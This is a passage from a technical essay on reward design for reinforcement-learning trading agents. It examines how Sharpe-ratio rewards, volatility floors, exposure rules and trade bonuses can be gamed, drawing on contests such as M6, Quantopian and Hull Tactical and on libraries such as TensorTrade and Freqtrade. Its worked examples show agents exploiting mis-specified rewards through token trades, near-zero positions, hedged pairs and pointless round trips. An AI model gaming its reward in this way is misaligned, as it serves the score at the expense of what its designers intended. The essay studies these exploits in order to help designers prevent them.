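Epsilon also changes what an agent learns from losses. In the earlier example of an asset that loses 0.02% a day relative to cash, the exact ratio stays at −0.02 until the agent sells everything, then jumps to zero.

With an epsilon of 0.01, the score is −0.010 when the agent is fully invested, −0.0067 when it is half invested and −0.0018 when it is a tenth invested. The score now rises smoothly to zero as the position shrinks, instead of jumping. If the asset really loses money, this slope helps the agent find the right decision. An epsilon of 1e-8 does not help in practice, because the score is still −0.0198 when the agent has only 0.01% of its capital invested.

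An agent responds to the edge it has measured, which is often negative early in training even when a profitable policy exists. While that edge is negative, a large epsilon rewards the agent for shrinking its positions before it has learned to trade profitably. The fix can therefore contribute to the problem it was meant to prevent, an agent that stops trading, although a reward based on profit would create the same incentive.

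Epsilon also doesn't stop a losing agent from seeking volatility. In this example, moving all the money into an asset with the same loss but twice the volatility raises the score from −0.010 to −0.0067. Halving the original position raises the score by the same amount, but it also halves the loss.

### A very large prize for holding cash

If the code counts cash interest as part of the return, a flat account earns *c* a day with no volatility, and its score is *c*/*e*. At 4% a year and an epsilon of 1e-8, that is about 16,000 per day, or 250,000 annualised, compared with 0.73 for a fully invested agent. Without epsilon the flat account's score would be undefined and the designer might notice the error, but adding epsilon lets the program run normally while heavily rewarding the agent for not trading.

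A larger constant lowers the score for holding cash, and in this example an epsilon above about 0.0053 would make full investment score higher than cash. But it would also change every other comparison the agent makes, whereas subtracting the interest removes the error without changing the rest of the reward.

Conventional portfolio software can have the same problem. In December 2023, a user of the investment-analysis website PortfoliosLab complained that its optimiser had recommended putting over 99% of a portfolio into a fund of US floating-rate notes, which is close to cash. PortfoliosLab explained that its default risk-free rate was 0%, so the fund's interest counted as excess return. The optimiser was not a learning agent, but an agent trained on the same score would have the same incentive.

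Subtracting interest that the account doesn't earn turns the reward for not trading into a penalty. TensorTrade (2019), an open-source library for training trading agents, calculated its Sharpe reward as the average return minus the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation plus 1e-9. An account whose value doesn't change scores 0 at the default risk-free rate of zero. If the designer sets the rate to 0.0001, the same account scores −0.0001 divided by 1e-9, which is −100,000.

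That looks like a strong incentive to trade, but an agent can escape it with a trivial position. The code measures returns as changes in the account's value in currency, so the rate of 0.0001 is a hundredth of a cent in a dollar account. Suppose the account holds $10,000 and the agent can buy the example asset:

| Amount invested | Daily score at a rate of 0 | Daily score at a rate of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
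| $0 | 0 | −100,000 |
| $1 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| $10,000 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Investing one dollar removes the whole penalty, and investing the other $9,999 adds only 0.01. The agent may not need to keep the dollar invested, because the code calculates the standard deviation from the account's recorded history. One price change on a small position makes the standard deviation positive for as long as that change remains in the history.

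Using currency also makes this epsilon weaker than it looks. In a $10,000 account, an agent gets half the full score with a position worth a ten-millionth of a dollar. TensorTrade's documentation for a later version, *Reward Scheme*, still describes a Sharpe reward with a risk-free rate, so designers should check what a flat account would score before changing that rate.

fynance handles the units more carefully, dividing an annual risk-free rate by the number of periods in a year before subtracting it from each return. The rate still has to match what the strategy earns on cash. If a designer enters 4% but the returns include no interest, a flat strategy scores about −16,000.

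### Inside the square root, or as a floor

The same constant can have very different effects depending on where it is added. Some code adds epsilon to the variance before taking the square root to get volatility, which makes the denominator √(*w*²*s*² + *e*). When the position is zero, an epsilon of 1e-8 inside the root gives a volatility of 1e-4, or 0.01% a day. This is 10,000 times larger than when the same epsilon is added outside the root.

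A hard floor uses the larger of the measured volatility and the minimum. The next table compares the three methods, each set to give a flat account a volatility of 0.01% a day.

| Share invested | 0.0001 added to volatility | 1e-8 added to variance | Floor of 0.0001 on volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| 1% | 50% | 71% | 100% |
| 10% | 91% | 99.5% | 100% |
| 100% | 99% | 99.995% | 100% |

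When volatility is below the hard floor, the score is proportional to profit. Above the floor, the score is the exact Sharpe ratio, so position size no longer affects it. The score therefore rewards the agent in the table for investing up to 1% of its capital, but not for investing more.

A designer can use this property to set a target. With a floor of 1% a day, the score of the example asset rises in proportion to the position until the agent is fully invested, then stays constant. Borrowing doesn't raise the score further, which is an advantage over adding 0.01 to the denominator. But it doesn't lower the score either, so an agent that can borrow still needs a separate limit.

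The high floor also favours volatile assets, because an agent below the floor can take on more volatility without lowering its score. A calm fund with a mean excess return of 0.01% a day and a volatility of 0.2% has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.79. With the floor at 1%, a fully invested agent scores 0.16 for holding it, compared with 0.48 for the example asset. An owner who can't borrow might welcome that choice, since the example asset earns three times as much, but the reward no longer ranks these investments by return relative to risk.

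### A floor on the running volatility

With the differential Sharpe ratio, a floor also limits how much a long flat spell can inflate the next reward. In the earlier example, an agent that waited 500 days before a 1% gain received a reward of 11.7 for the gain, more than the 9.2 it had lost by waiting.

A floor of 0.5% a day would cut the reward for that gain to about 2.0. The agent would lose about 7.4 in reward by waiting, so waiting for the inflated reward would no longer be worthwhile. But the floor has to be high enough to take effect. With a minimum variance of 1e-8, or a volatility of 0.01%, the agent would have to stay flat for about 900 days before the floor changed anything.

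Abbade and Costa (2026), in *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments*, use a floor of this kind. Their simulator for trading NASDAQ 100 stocks rewards agents by a differential Sharpe ratio, minus a penalty when losses from a previous peak deepen. The denominator is √max(variance, *ε*), where *ε* is a minimum variance whose value they don't give. They also update the volatility with the latest return before dividing by it, which limits the reward for a single gain after a long wait.

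Agents trained in this simulator kept trading. The best agent, trained using PPO with tuned settings, returned 34% in the test period when trades cost a fixed 0.1%, and 25% when the simulator modelled market impact. The benchmark, a fund that holds the same index with equal weights, returned 19%. Modelling market impact reduced the agent's turnover from 1.3% to 1.1% and its volatility from 19% to 15%, still far higher than the volatility of an account mostly in cash.

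Another agent, trained with TD3 on default settings, responded much more strongly. Its daily turnover fell from 19% under the fixed cost to 1% under market impact, and its daily trading costs fell from $200,000 to $8,000. Its return fell only from 22% to 18%, so most of the trading it gave up had added little to its return. It still had a volatility of 12%, so its low turnover alone was not evidence that it had nearly stopped.

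Every agent in Abbade and Costa's stock-trading experiment had the variance floor, so the results can't show whether the floor kept the agents active. A direct test would be to train the same agents with different floors and compare their average exposure, but such tests appear to be rare.

Abbade and Costa's printed reward formula also omits a term of the standard differential ratio, equal to half the running Sharpe ratio. Under this formula, an agent that maintains a daily ratio of 0.1 would receive an average of about −0.05 a day instead of zero. An agent that never trades would receive exactly zero, because the floor keeps its score defined. An active agent still earns positive rewards while it builds up its record, but over a long episode the later penalties could outweigh those rewards and make never trading the better policy.

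### Special scores for zero volatility

Other programs assign a score directly when volatility is zero. Freqtrade, an open-source cryptocurrency trading bot, does this when it tunes a strategy's settings. An optimiser, rather than a reinforcement learning agent, searches for the settings that score best, but it can exploit a badly chosen score in much the same way.

Freqtrade's *SortinoHyperOptLossDaily* uses the Sortino ratio, a relative of the Sharpe ratio that counts only returns below a target, here zero, as risk. If the record contains no losing day, the downside deviation is zero and the function assigns a score of −20, even if the strategy made money. According to a comment in the code, this score is meant to make clear that the result is not optimal.

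An agent can avoid the penalty with one token trade, provided the trade loses money. Over 365 days, a single loss with no other trades gives a score of −1 whatever its size, because the size cancels out, as it did for a single winning trade under the Sharpe ratio.

A losing trade can help a profitable strategy even more. A strategy that makes ten trades on different days and gains 1% on each after costs scores −20. The function deducts 0.05% from every trade for slippage, the difference between the expected price and the price obtained, so an eleventh trade that otherwise breaks even counts as a small loss. Adding that trade on another day raises the score to 199, although it makes the strategy slightly less profitable.

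Freqtrade's version of the Sharpe ratio gives 0 to a record with no trades and −100 to one whose trades all made the same profit. It measures how much profits vary between trades instead of between days, so a record with one trade always gets −100. The first trade therefore lowers the score even if it makes a large gain.

A second trade with a different profit removes the penalty. Over a year, gains of 1% and 1.1% of the starting balance give a score of 2.2, and gains of 1% and 1.01% give 21. The score keeps rising as the two gains get closer, then drops to −100 when they are identical. Users can also require a minimum number of trades, but that doesn't fix the score itself.

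*Clipping* limits the score after the code calculates it, so that one extreme value can't dominate training. TorchTrade's *Reward Functions*, part of the documentation for a reinforcement learning library, describes an optional reward that calculates a running Sharpe ratio from the account's entire history and limits it to the range from −10 to 10. The documentation warns that this reward is unstable while the history is short. If the first two gains are 1% and 1.01%, for example, the unclipped ratio is above 100.

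Clipping the ratio doesn't remove the incentive behind an extreme score. Suppose a designer clips the daily ratio at 10 but forgets to subtract annual interest of 4% from returns. Any nonzero position of up to 0.16% of capital then receives the maximum score of 10, while a fully invested agent gets about 0.05. The agent still has a strong incentive to shrink its position to 0.16%, though not to go lower. Clipping the annualised ratio at 10 instead would raise this threshold to about 2.6%, which is still a tiny position.

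The Sharpe function in NautilusTrader, a trading platform, returns "not a number", the code for an undefined result, when the standard deviation is below about 2e-16. One of the platform's tests checks this with ten identical daily returns of 1%. The function is for performance reports, where this is a sensible choice because it avoids presenting an arbitrary score as a measurement.

A training program can't pass that result to the agent, because one undefined reward can make the network's weights undefined too. The designer has to replace the value or discard the episode. The rule still applies only to accounts with practically no volatility. An agent that puts $1 of a $1 million account into the example asset has a daily volatility of 1e-8, well above NautilusTrader's threshold, and gets the same Sharpe ratio as an agent that invests the full million.

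## Requiring a minimum exposure

A designer can also leave the reward unchanged and restrict the agent's actions so that it must hold a position. The Sharpe ratio doesn't determine how large that position should be, and *Finance-Grounded Optimization For Algorithmic Trading* (2025) makes the same point about the standard Sharpe loss. The designer therefore has to provide guidance on size, and the simplest way is a rule.

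The rule can set a floor on gross exposure (longs plus shorts) or net exposure (longs minus shorts). A designer can instead remove the neutral option, so the agent must be either long or short. Or the agent can choose what to hold while a formula scales the whole portfolio to a target volatility.

A minimum-exposure rule, whatever its form, has to state how much exposure is required. QuantConnect's *Quant League*, a contest for teams that write trading algorithms, requires an algorithm to be invested at all times. Taken literally, this would allow an algorithm to comply by holding a single share.

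An agent that must keep at least 25% of its capital in the example asset, and can hold up to 100%, gains or loses something every day. It therefore keeps learning about the asset, which an agent in cash does not. But it can still fall into the trap described earlier. If the reward is profit and the agent randomly picks either 25% or 100% each day, the extra gain from the larger position and the cost of switching are both three quarters of what they were between 0% and 100%, so the dividing line stays at 35%. An agent that picks the larger position less often than that learns to stay at 25%, where it earns 1.9% a year instead of 7.6%.

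A Sharpe-rewarded agent has even less reason to leave the floor, because a 25% position and a 100% position both score 0.48.

### The M6 competition

The M6 forecasting competition, which ran from 2022 to 2023, required human competitors to maintain a minimum gross exposure. Every four weeks, teams chose weights for 50 large US stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds. The absolute values of the weights had to add up to between 0.25 and 1. The score, which the organisers called the information ratio, was the total log return divided by the standard deviation of daily log returns. The formula did not subtract interest from returns or add interest on idle money. Dividing a full-year score by about 15 gives a rough annual Sharpe ratio.

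A team at the floor could score as well as one that invested everything, or slightly better, because the score used log returns.

The floor also kept teams from sitting out a bad year. *M6 Investment Challenge* (Staněk, 2024) reports an average score of −3.06 over the full competition. If the rules had let teams stay in cash and scored that as zero, a team that did so would have beaten the average.

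Staněk asked whether the best scores showed skill. With 163 teams and one year of data, a standard test for equal Sharpe ratios always found differences in simulations, even when there were none. After correcting the test, Staněk got a p-value of 0.926, so the real scores were compatible with every team having the same expected ratio. If the teams had chosen at random, the 99th percentile of their scores would have been about 29.8, and the actual figure was 26.2. A simulated team that averaged almost twice the market's score finished in the top ten only 14.6% of the time.

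Because the prizes went to the highest ranks, teams also had an incentive to make their scores move differently from everyone else's. Most teams held mainly long positions, so selling short would do this. Staněk calculated a strategy that shorted heavily when behind and copied the crowd when ahead. In simulations it won 1.9% of the time, compared with 0.6% for a random portfolio, although its average score was −6.78 and the random portfolio's was 2.96. It also finished near the bottom unusually often. When Staněk resampled the real prices and submissions instead, the strategy's chance of winning rose to 5.9%.

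The actual results fit this pattern. Of the 25 top-five places across the four quarters and the full year, teams with an above-median share of long positions took only one. That doesn't prove the teams that took the other 24 were playing for rank. A trading agent rewarded by its own ratio has no rivals, so the rank incentive wouldn't apply. The finding about luck does apply, because a designer who trains many agents and keeps the one with the best year may just be picking a lucky one.

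### Shorting to reduce volatility

*Quasi-average predictions and regression to the trend* (Vilar, 2024) describes an M6 entry that bought stocks that had beaten half of the 100 assets over 120 trading days, excluding any that had beaten 85% of them over the latest 40. After the first quarter, Vilar put two thirds of the portfolio into these stocks and one third into short positions in the funds. He expected the short positions to raise the ratio by reducing volatility more than returns, and this reasoning applies directly to trading agents.

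His score for the year was 1.301, compared with 0.4535 for the benchmark, and he came 36th. This isn't a clean test of the hedge, because the first quarter's portfolio had no short positions and the results cover only one year. But the hedged portfolio also had a higher ratio than the unhedged one on historical data, with returns close to the benchmark's.

Vilar's gross exposure was 100%, four times the minimum, while his net exposure was only a third of his capital. The minimum did not affect the reduction in risk.

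Miguel Perez Michaus came second in the M6 "duathlon", which combined forecasting and investment. In an account quoted by Staněk, he said he sometimes shorted SHY, a fund of short-dated US Treasury bonds, and bought IEF, which holds longer-dated ones. He described the position as having almost no volatility. Depending on the market and the leaderboard, he used it when he wanted to take little risk without breaking the rules.

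### How a pair gets around a gross floor

Suppose two funds each have a daily volatility of 1% and their returns have a correlation of 0.99. An agent puts 12.5% of its capital into one and shorts the same amount of the other. Its gross exposure is 25%, so it meets the M6 minimum. If *g* is the gross exposure, *s* the volatility of each fund and *ρ* the correlation, the volatility of the pair is

(*g*/2) × *s* × √(2(1 − *ρ*))

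The pair's volatility is 0.0177% a day, about one-fourteenth of the 0.25% for a plain 25% position in either fund. It falls further as the funds become more correlated, and at a correlation of 0.999 it is about one forty-fifth of the plain position's volatility.

To have a high Sharpe ratio, the pair needs a positive average return as well as low volatility, but the return can be small. In the next table, the first fund has the example asset's mean excess return of 0.03% a day, and the second has 0.025%. Every row has a gross exposure of 25%. These worked examples exclude trading costs and fees for borrowing shares.

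| Long first fund | Short second fund | Excess return per year | Annual Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0% | 1.9% | 0.48 |
| 20% | 5% | 1.2% | 0.50 |
| 15% | 10% | 0.5% | 0.60 |
| 13% | 12% | 0.2% | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 12.5% | 0.16% | 0.56 |

A Sharpe-rewarded agent should move most of the way towards the even pair, giving up nearly nine tenths of its profit. An agent held at the minimum exposure would have this incentive, and so would one with no minimum, so the rule fails to prevent the move but doesn't cause it.

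If the code counts 4% interest on cash as return, the incentive is much stronger. The even pair then scores about 14 even if the two funds earn the same return, compared with 1.5 for a plain 25% position.

The pair would also pass one of the simplest checks, which is to measure average gross exposure. This can identify an agent with tiny positions, but here the average would be 25%, so the designer also has to look at the account's volatility.

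M6 shows that people who know the scoring rule can find such positions, but not that a learning agent would. Michaus knew what the two bond funds held and could see the leaderboard, while an agent has to discover the relationship between the funds from prices and noisy rewards. The table gives some reason to expect it could, since the ratio rises with each step towards the 13%/12% pair, and an agent that adjusts its weights gradually needs that steady improvement. An agent can't build the pair if it can't sell short or trades only one asset.

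*Single-stage portfolio optimization with automated machine learning for M6* provides the closest M6 evidence on learned strategies. Its 2024 system returned 9.5% with a ratio of 5.045 when tested on the competition's data. Those figures imply a daily volatility of about 1.8%, so the system was taking substantial risk. However, it learned portfolio weights with an optimiser, not by reinforcement learning, and the result doesn't isolate the effect of the minimum exposure requirement.

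### Net floors and compulsory bets

The evenly matched pair fails a net floor because its net exposure is zero. But Vilar's hedged portfolio would have passed a net floor of 25%, and an agent could hedge away much more of its volatility by using funds of unequal volatility. Suppose one fund has a daily volatility of 1% and another 2%, again with a correlation of 0.99. An agent that is 50% long the calmer fund and 25% short the other has a net exposure of 25%. Its daily volatility is about 0.07%, less than a third of what it would be with only a 25% long position in the calmer fund.

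The agent can meet the rule even more simply by buying something close to cash. If it can hold a bond fund with a daily volatility of 0.1%, a 25% position has a daily volatility of 0.025%. A designer can exclude such funds or cap gross exposure, but each fix depends on which assets the agent can trade.

In a market with one risky asset, the agent has nothing to hedge with, so a net floor forces it to take market exposure. It must then stay invested even when the correct decision is to hold only cash, as in the second explanation. If the asset loses 0.02% a day relative to cash, a 25% floor costs about 1.3% a year and a 100% floor about 5%.

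Removing the neutral action is stricter still, because the agent is then always fully exposed. In a market with no average gain, such as a currency pair, the best an agent without an edge can do is pick a side and hold it. At the example asset's volatility, about 16% a year, it takes that risk for no expected reward. If it keeps switching sides at random and trading costs 0.05% of the amount traded, it also loses about 12.6% a year.

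Théate and Ernst's results on index funds suggest that removing the neutral action doesn't necessarily make an agent trade either. When every permitted position loses money, the Sharpe reward can be higher for the more volatile one.

A temporary floor may still be useful. The designer could impose it while the agent learns to trade profitably, then remove it and continue training, as in the earlier test that starts from a good policy.

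### Scaling positions to a target volatility

A volatility target sets the position size by formula. The agent chooses the direction and the mix of assets, and the program multiplies the whole portfolio by the target volatility divided by the portfolio's estimated volatility. With a target of 10% a year, or 0.63% a day, the example asset would get 63% of the capital, or half that if its volatility doubled.

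This removes the conflict between raising the Sharpe ratio and raising profit when the agent chooses a position size. If every portfolio has a volatility of 10%, one with a Sharpe ratio of 0.48 makes 4.8% a year more than cash, and one with a ratio of 0.70 makes 7% more. Forgetting to subtract interest also no longer favours small positions, because the error adds the same amount to every portfolio's ratio.

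The scaling has to come after the agent's last decision. If the agent can multiply the scaled position by a number between 0 and 1, it can choose 0.01, and the reward again doesn't depend on position size. If the agent proposes weights that are all zero, scaling them would require dividing by zero, so the program needs a default portfolio.

The agent can no longer use hedged pairs to avoid risk, but large hedged positions can become very risky if the correlation falls. To reach the 10% volatility target, the 13%/12% pair from the table would need to be about 403% long and 372% short. If the correlation then fell from 0.99 to 0.90, the account's volatility would rise from 10% to 28%. Capping gross exposure at 200% would prevent this, but it would also limit the pair's volatility to about 2.6%, so the agent could again take less risk than the designer intended.

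Even with a single asset, the result depends on the volatility estimate. Suppose recent daily volatility is 0.5%, so the program sets the position at 126% of capital. If daily volatility suddenly rises to 2%, the account has an annualised volatility of 40% until the estimate adjusts.

A target also forces the agent to take the same amount of risk when it has no edge, which leads to losses. If its best available strategy has a Sharpe ratio of −0.3, the agent would lose about 3% a year relative to cash at a target of 10% volatility, and more at a higher target.

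### Combining limits at Quantopian

Quantopian, a platform that invested in trading algorithms written by the public, ran contests whose early scoring rewarded inactivity. The score combined ranks on several measures, and one entrant counted in *Optimizing an algo to maximize contest score* that five of the seven depended on volatility. Another entrant pointed out in *Quantopian contest criteria and high risk high reward algos* that using low leverage could improve an algorithm's rank on three measures and hurt it on only one.

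A forum post, *Mystery at Contest 34/35...Case of Flawed Scoring System*, describes an entry that led the contest for a couple of weeks. Its annual return was 0.0003249%, or about $3 on a $1 million account, which ranked 300th. Its volatility of 0.00009459% ranked first, and its Sharpe ratio was 3.486. The entry later vanished from the leaderboard, and the poster understood that Quantopian had disqualified it.

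The poster said the problem was that the calculation didn't subtract a risk-free rate of about 1.05%. Subtracting it would have given the entry a Sharpe ratio of roughly −11,000. But an account with that return evidently wasn't earning interest on its cash, so the subtraction would have penalized the entry for holding idle money rather than corrected its ratio.

Quantopian then added exposure rules. Its *Contest 38 Rules Changes* required gross leverage of at least 0.7 at the end of each day. *A New Contest is Coming*, in its draft of 31 January 2018, raised the minimum to 0.8 and set a maximum of 1.1. Average daily turnover had to be between 5% and 65% over 90 days. Net exposure was capped at 10% in either direction, rather than given a minimum.

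Quantopian gave reasons other than preventing inactivity for these limits. It said the leverage minimum would help the move to a contest for long-short stock strategies. It wanted a minimum turnover because an algorithm that trades rarely takes longer to evaluate, and a maximum because trading costs would reduce the returns of a very active one. At the planned slippage of 0.05% of each trade, a 5% daily turnover costs about 0.6% a year and a 65% turnover about 8%.

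The rules also excluded some genuine traders. One participant objected that an algorithm that closed all its positions every evening could not qualify, however well it traded during the day.

A minimum gross exposure leaves plenty of room for offsetting positions when net exposure is near zero. Quantopian limited each position to 5% of the portfolio, which rules out a single large offsetting pair but still allows many small ones. The new score added a floor on volatility as another safeguard. Entrants discussing the contest tutorial on Quantopian posted code that divides each day's return by the algorithm's recent volatility, or by 2% a year if that is higher, and adds up the results.

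That floor could change the order of the entries. *Curious to know the formula Q uses to evaluate contest algorithms* lists a Contest 36 winner with a 3.9% return, 0.42% volatility and a Sharpe ratio of 9.3, and a Contest 35 winner with a 5.1% return, 1.85% volatility and a Sharpe ratio of 2.7. Both volatilities are below the 2% floor, so the new method would have given the entries scores of about 2.0 and 2.5 for a year, putting the Contest 35 winner ahead.

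Some entrants thought the floor was a mistake. In *Simulating High Leverage Execution of Q low volatility market neutral strategy*, one of them tested his own strategy on 2016 data with five times the leverage. Its annual return rose from 2.9% to 13.2% and its volatility from 1.6% to 6.9%, but its Sharpe ratio barely changed, from 1.8 to 1.84. He argued that a fund should welcome low volatility if it plans to borrow and scale up its algorithms anyway.

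This is a fair objection to exposure floors in general, since an owner who can multiply every position has less reason to care how large the agent makes them. But the contest leader with the $3 return would have needed positions about 100,000 times as large to reach 10% volatility, and no market would fill those orders at the simulated prices.

The leverage cap of 1.1 also meant that an algorithm below the 2% volatility floor couldn't simply take larger positions to reach it. Another entrant in the same thread submitted a version that held fewer stocks, and reported that it was scoring better than his more diversified one.

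### Penalising returns below the market

The Hull Tactical competition on Kaggle (2025 to 2026) penalised entrants who fell behind the market, but didn't require a minimum exposure. Each day, a model chose how much to invest in the S&P 500, from nothing to twice its capital. Hull Tactical's *What's the Point of Kaggle?* (2025) says the sponsor, an investment adviser, wanted to learn how well outsiders could do on the problem and how they approached it.

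In *hull_tactical_market_prediction_using_hyperopt*, the entrant sudo-de describes the score as a Sharpe ratio with penalties for volatility well above the market's and for returns that don't beat the market. The limit was 120% of the market's volatility.

A simple penalty shows why this discourages small positions. It is an illustration, not the competition's formula. Let the example asset be the market, and divide the agent's ratio by 1 plus its shortfall in annual return, in percentage points:

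| Share invested | Shortfall | Ratio | Score after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.5 points | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 3.8 points | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 120% | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The penalty also lowers the scores of agents that make only a few tiny gains. The earlier agent, with ten gains of 0.01% and a ratio of 3.2, would score only 0.38. If each gain were 1%, it would beat the market and keep the full 3.2, so an agent could still trade rarely if its trades made enough money.

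Unlike a floor, the penalty doesn't force the agent into a falling market, because an agent in cash beats a falling market. It does lower a cautious agent's reward in a rising one. An agent without an edge can avoid both penalties by always holding the index, which may be a sensible default but won't satisfy a designer who wanted market timing.

*S&P 500 Betting with Transformers* describes one entry, a neural network trained on a modified Sharpe ratio to choose the daily allocation. It scored 1.40 on the test data under the competition's measure, close to the market's 1.42. Given the penalty for low returns, this suggests that the network stayed substantially invested. But it was a single model trained by supervised learning, and its training objective differed slightly from the competition's score, so the result can't show whether the penalties would stop a reinforcement learning agent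 from moving to cash.

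## Paying for trades and penalising inactivity

A designer can leave the agent free to hold cash but reward it less for doing nothing. The usual argument is that extra reward for activity keeps an untrained agent trying trades, so that it doesn't settle on holding cash before it has found a good one.

Designers encourage trading in four main ways. They give the agent a bonus for each trade, give it a bonus for each period in which it holds a position, penalise it for idle cash, or set a target number of trades. All four reward something that is easier to produce than profit.

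### The cheapest way to earn a bonus

Suppose the reward is daily profit as a fraction of the account, plus 0.001 for every trade, and trading costs 0.1% of the amount traded. Trading 0.1% of the account then reduces the reward by only 0.000001 (0.001 × 0.001), so the agent keeps 99.9% of the bonus even if the trade has no expected profit. One such trade a day yields a reward of 0.252 in a year, more than three times the 0.076 from investing everything in the example asset.

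The next table shows how other bonuses change the exploit, using worked examples in which the asset has no average gain and the agent can make at most one trade a day.

| Bonus | Most rewarding pointless trading | Bonus per year | Trading cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 per trade | 0.1% of capital every day, or less | 0.252 | 0.00025 |
| 0.001 for each of the first ten trades | Ten trades of 0.1% of capital, or less | 0.010 | 0.00001 |
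| 0.05% of the amount traded | None | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2% of the amount traded | All capital, bought one day and sold the next | 0.504 | 0.252 |

Scaling the bonus by trade size removes the advantage of tiny trades, but it is equivalent to lowering the trading cost in the reward. With a bonus of 0.05% of each trade, the agent acts as if a round trip cost 0.1% instead of 0.2%. A trade with an edge of 0.15% then looks profitable, although it loses 0.05%. Once the bonus exceeds the cost, the agent does best by trading as much as it can. In the last row, it spends about a quarter of the account on costs, far more than with a flat bonus.

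Capping the number of rewarded trades limits the total reward from token trades, but the agent has no further reason to trade once it has made its ten token trades. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes a similar point about bonuses in general, that a one-time bonus can't accumulate but can still change which behaviour the agent prefers. The designer could also require a minimum trade size, but with these numbers the cost equals the bonus only when the agent trades its entire capital.

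A penalty on idle cash is harder to avoid with a token trade because it depends on how much the agent invests. Suppose the designer subtracts 0.1 times the uninvested share from the annual Sharpe ratio. A fully invested agent still scores 0.48 with the example asset, while one with 1% invested scores 0.38. This gives the agent a reason to invest more, which the Sharpe ratio alone does not. The penalty also makes some losing assets score better than cash. If an asset's ratio is −0.05, full investment scores −0.05 and cash scores −0.10.

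### A portfolio model that drifted into cash

Pishehvar's tax-aware portfolio model combined several of these remedies. It was trained with PPO on six goals, including short-term gains, capital preservation and tax-loss harvesting, with one goal drawn at random for each episode. The reward for one goal was a Sharpe measure adjusted by penalties and bonuses, and the rewards for most of the others appear to include a Sharpe measure too.

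In early experiments, the policy gave every stock a weight of zero. Pishehvar calls this a local optimum and explains that holding avoids trading costs while still benefiting from rising markets. The point about costs matches the trap described earlier, but an agent can benefit from rising markets only if it already owns shares.

Pishehvar's first change was to make cash an explicit choice with its own learned score. The model converts the scores for cash and each stock into weights that add up to 100%. The agent can no longer end up in cash merely by failing to choose anything else, but it can still choose cash.

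A separate part of the model chose "hold", "buy" or "sell" for each stock, and it had learned to choose "hold" every time. The simulator now trades whenever a stock's target weight differs from its current weight by more than one percentage point, even if the model chooses "hold". Pishehvar also added a training term meant to keep the choice of action from becoming too predictable. The printed formula for this term has the wrong sign, probably because of a misprint.

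The reward includes a penalty of 0.3 times the share of cash above 5%, and a further penalty when the market rises. An agent entirely in cash therefore loses at least 0.285 in reward per step. When the goal is to beat an equally weighted portfolio, the reward multiplies the difference in returns by 50. Other terms aside, moving entirely to cash then raises the expected reward only if the agent expects the stocks to fall by more than 0.57% in a day. Agents will rarely expect a fall that large, so the penalty works much like a rule to keep at least 95% of the portfolio in stocks. It applies even when the goal is to preserve capital.

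A much smaller penalty, 0.005, applies when the agent has made no trades for more than 10 steps. One token trade every tenth step would avoid it. Because of the one-point threshold, an ordinary trade has to exceed 1% of the portfolio, and the model's turnover penalty on a trade of that size is about 0.0005, a tenth of the penalty for a single inactive step. The printed formula could also mean that, after the first 10 steps of an episode, the penalty applies to every step without a trade, so the agent would need a token trade at each one. Pishehvar doesn't report that any agent made token trades to avoid this penalty.

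But another part of the reward, a bonus for selling shares and reinvesting the proceeds in the same step, did lead to overtrading. In preliminary experiments, policies with high turnover exploited this bonus and made training unstable, so Pishehvar limited turnover to 25% of the portfolio's value per step.

That limit controls how much the agent trades, while the bonus depends only on the fraction of the proceeds it reinvests. An agent that sells 1% of its portfolio and immediately buys another stock with the proceeds would earn the full bonus. The formula for the turnover penalty exempts such swaps, so the agent could make one at every step without reaching the limit.

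Pishehvar tested the reinvestment bonus in 100 simulated markets. Selling and reinvesting earned an average reward of 0.025, compared with −0.018 for selling and keeping the cash. This confirms that the reward favours reinvestment. The test didn't include an agent that didn't sell, so it can't show whether the reward also favours needless trades.

The paper reports no experiment that removes the cash option or either penalty individually, so it doesn't show which change, if any, got the agent out of cash. The main backtest covers only 14 trading days in June 2026, with no trading costs. One version of the model lost 5.1%, while an equally weighted portfolio of the same ten stocks lost 8.0%. An agent with 36% in cash and the rest spread equally across those stocks would also have lost about 5.1%. The results table doesn't list cash holdings, so readers can't tell whether the model lost less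 just because it held cash.

### Position and entry bonuses in trading software

Trading libraries include similar bonuses in their example reward schemes, often without a Sharpe ratio. TensorTrade's documentation describes a *SimpleProfit* scheme that gives the agent −1 for not holding a trade, 1 for holding one and 2 for buying. When the agent sells, it receives a value based on its profit or loss.

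Over 252 steps, an agent that never buys scores −252, while one that buys at the start and never sells scores 253. The second agent gets that score even if the asset loses half its value, because the loss counts only when it sells. If the reward for a sale is the fractional profit, a 20% gain adds 0.2, less than the agent gets for holding any position for one more step. According to the documentation, the scheme prioritises trading over not trading, but most of the reward comes from holding a position. The description gives no minimum position size, so a token holding might be enough to earn that reward.

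A holding bonus can also encourage the agent to prolong an episode. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* warns of this effect for repeated bonuses. If a simulator stops after a large loss, an agent that collects a bonus at each step has a reason to keep its positions small and safe.

Freqtrade's *Reinforcement Learning*, the documentation for the learning module of its cryptocurrency bot, gives an example that rewards the agent for opening a position and subtracts 1 for each candle (one period of price data) it stays idle. In a 2024 version of the accompanying code, the agent receives 25 for each entry. For closing a position within 300 candles, it receives 150 times the fractional profit, or 300 times if the profit exceeds a threshold, which is 2.5% with the documentation's settings. While the agent holds a position, it also receives a small penalty that grows with time.

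Freqtrade's environment code sets the simulator's default fee at 0.15% for each purchase or sale. An agent that buys and then sells one candle later at the same price loses about 0.3%, which reduces its reward from 25 to 24.55. The next table compares three ways an agent can act over 100 candles.

| Behaviour | Reward | Change in account |
|---|---|---|
| Stay flat | −100 | 0% |
| Make one trade that gains 5% after fees | About 24 | +5% |
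| Make 50 pointless round trips | About 1,230 | −14% |

A limit on losses could interrupt these pointless round trips. The documentation's sample settings end an episode when the account has lost more than 2%, which would take about seven round trips. By then the agent would have collected about 170 in reward, seven times the reward for the profitable trade.

Freqtrade warns users that the example isn't for live trading and that a badly trained agent may find "cheats" that raise its reward without making winning trades. These calculations show that the example rewards such behaviour, but they don't show that a trained agent has learned it. Pishehvar's account of the reinvestment bonus is a rare published report of overtrading after a designer added an incentive to trade.

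### Target numbers of trades

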